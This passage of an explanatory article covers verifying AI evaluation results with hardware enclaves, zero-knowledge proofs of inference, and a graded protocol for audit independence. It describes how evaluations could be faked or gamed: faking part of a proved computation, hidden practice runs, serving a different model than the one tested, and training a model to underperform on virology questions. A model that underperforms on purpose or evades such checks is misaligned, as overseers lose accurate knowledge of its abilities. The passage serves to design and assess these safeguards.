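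These costs are small for a test of a few hundred questions. If the 400 answers in the biology test averaged 500 tokens, the prototype would produce them for less than $12, although it would take about 30 hours. The main obstacle is the size of the model. Some graphics chips now have enclaves, and Song cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 in which protection reduced output by 2.9 percent when the chip handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4 percent when it handled one. But according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current systems are typically impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

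Readers of a hardware attestation have to trust the chip's manufacturer to have designed the enclave well and to protect its keys. Researchers have broken into several kinds of enclave, and most enclaves offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access. This is a greater problem for AI evaluations than for ordinary cloud computing, because the developer may have a reason to attack the chip and may own the building it is in. Running the test in somebody else's data center would help. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating the test on different manufacturers' chips, so that readers can choose which to trust. But a single broken chip could then leak the model's weights and the test questions.

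### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs, and it doesn't require trust in a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. For each answer, the developer writes the model's computation as a very large set of equations, commits to all the values in them, and shows that the equations hold at random points it could not choose. If the answer did not come from the committed weights, this check would almost certainly fail.

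*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first end-to-end demonstration of such proofs for evaluation results. Its method can combine the proofs for a whole test set into a single proof of the score, which keeps individual answers private. The models were tiny by current standards. The language models among them were about the size of GPT-2, from 2019, and needed a separate proof for every token.

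Proofs have since become much faster. The table takes its figures for ZKML, zkLLM and zkGPT from Song, and its VerInf figure from Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The times are only roughly comparable because the systems ran on different hardware and proved somewhat different things.

| System | Model | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
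| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2, 81 million parameters | 3,652 seconds |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 22 seconds |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,000 tokens |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | About 23 seconds per 1,000 tokens |

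FlashProve is a research prototype from Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that each proof is about 19 megabytes and that an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Producing the proofs took 72 to 94 times as much graphics-chip time as just running the model. That is too much computation for proving every conversation with a popular chatbot, but not for proving the answers in a test. If each question and answer fit within FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens, one chip could prove all 400 answers in the biology test in about an hour.

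The proof would apply only to a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Developers normally serve models with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 normally generated replies matched the whole-number model's first choice of token at every position. A developer that tested one version and served the other would be testing a slightly different model from the one people use. FlashProve's main benchmark also checked only one token per request. An optional setting checks every token but accepts some that were not the model's first choice.

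*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a whole reply, including where it stopped and any random choices of words. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so the biology test would cost about $26 and take ten hours on one graphics chip. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one leaks a little information, and about 19,000 would reveal the weights, so Solberg intends the system for models whose weights are already public. Like FlashProve, Sable uses whole numbers, and its top choice of token matched the ordinary model's at 86.3 percent of positions.

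Other systems save time by proving only a random sample of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), committing to a model's entire computation took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of a model with 7 billion parameters. Song's system also works with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, but at its default settings, a provider could fake just under half of the computation every time and still pass. This check would catch a developer that used a cheaper model for the whole test, but could easily miss one that replaced 50 of 400 answers.

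### Grading an audit by its weakest part

Strong evidence about the computation is of limited use if, for example, the developer can dismiss the auditor. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels rate an audit on a single scale, but the protocol that Ghanem and Al-Bander published in September 2026 gives separate grades for three kinds of independence. The audit's grade is the lowest of the three. This is a condensed version of their scale.

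| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the audited system | What the evidence consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited team itself | The same AI model, tools and hosting | The audited party's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organization | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | Logs that the company controls |
| 2 | A separate organization that the company pays | At most a cloud provider | Signed logs whose hashes an outside witness holds |
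| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays | No AI components, and the auditor gets its data independently | Records from attested hardware or cryptographic proofs |

The protocol was designed for audits of AI agents, so applying it to the biology test takes some judgment. The certifier scores 2 for control because it is a separate company that the developer chose and paid. It scores 0 for evidence because its three documents all came from the developer. The audit therefore scores 0 overall, whatever its grade for shared components.

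Opening the original logs would raise the evidence grade to 1, and having a witness hold their hashes would raise it to 2. Running the test in an enclave would raise the evidence from the runs to 3, but the audit could get no more than a 2 while the developer was paying the certifier. It might well get less, because the evidence grade is that of the weakest record the conclusion depends on. If the only record of the blind grading were a spreadsheet the developer controlled, the audit would get at most a 1, even with a perfect enclave.

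The grade for shared components matters when an auditor uses AI. A certifier that had the developer's own model check the biologists' grades would get a 0, because the same model tends to make the same mistakes. Adding more AI checkers helps less than one might expect. If the mistakes of n checkers have a correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent checkers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44.

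Using the lowest grade as the overall grade prevents a company from making up for worthless evidence by hiring a prestigious auditor. But it can also rank audits in the wrong order. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, an internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3 caught and reported 51.6 percent of the type of fault it was worst at finding. An outside firm with a 2 for everything managed only 45.8 percent, despite its higher overall grade. These percentages follow from assumed values, not measurements, so they show only that the ranking can go wrong, not how often. Ghanem and Al-Bander require auditors to publish all three grades.

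### What a verified record leaves open

Even an audit with a 3 for everything would not show that the protocol was sound, because an enclave would run the 80 questions faithfully even if they were badly chosen.

It also would not show that the developer had not trained the model for the test, for instance to answer questions about virology laboratories poorly. Showing that would require evidence about training, which is much harder to get. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs of training for models of up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, a proof for 512 tokens took about 131 seconds, whereas developers train leading models on trillions of tokens. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that such proofs could work for the most advanced models, but acknowledge that regulators currently rely on what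 developers report about their own training. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list verifying training data and making audits verifiable in general as unsolved problems.

Every one of these methods also allows hidden runs, because a valid proof covers only one run. The enclave in Schnabl and colleagues' design publishes a signed statement when it starts, before it receives the model, so readers could compare the number of sessions with the number of reported scores. But a developer that has the questions can first run the test on its own computers, where no enclave keeps a record. In the biology example, the developer wrote the questions. A certifier could prevent these practice runs by writing new questions and sending them straight to the enclave.

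A proof about the tested model applies to the one in use only if someone checks that they are the same. Comparing the hashes of their weights would expose the April retraining. But for the biology test, the team first removes the model's trained refusals, which changes the weights, so the hashes would not match. Schnabl and colleagues describe an enclave that can compress a model and sign the hashes of the versions before and after, and they note that the same step could cover further training. An enclave could therefore take the released model's weights, remove the refusals itself and certify that the tested version came from those weights.

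The developer could still publish the right hash while serving a different model. South and colleagues suggest that users challenge the provider to prove which model produced a particular answer. The provider can answer users immediately and produce the proof later, so the challenges need not slow the service. If another model were answering a tenth of requests, 22 random challenges would have about a 90 percent chance of catching at least one of its answers.
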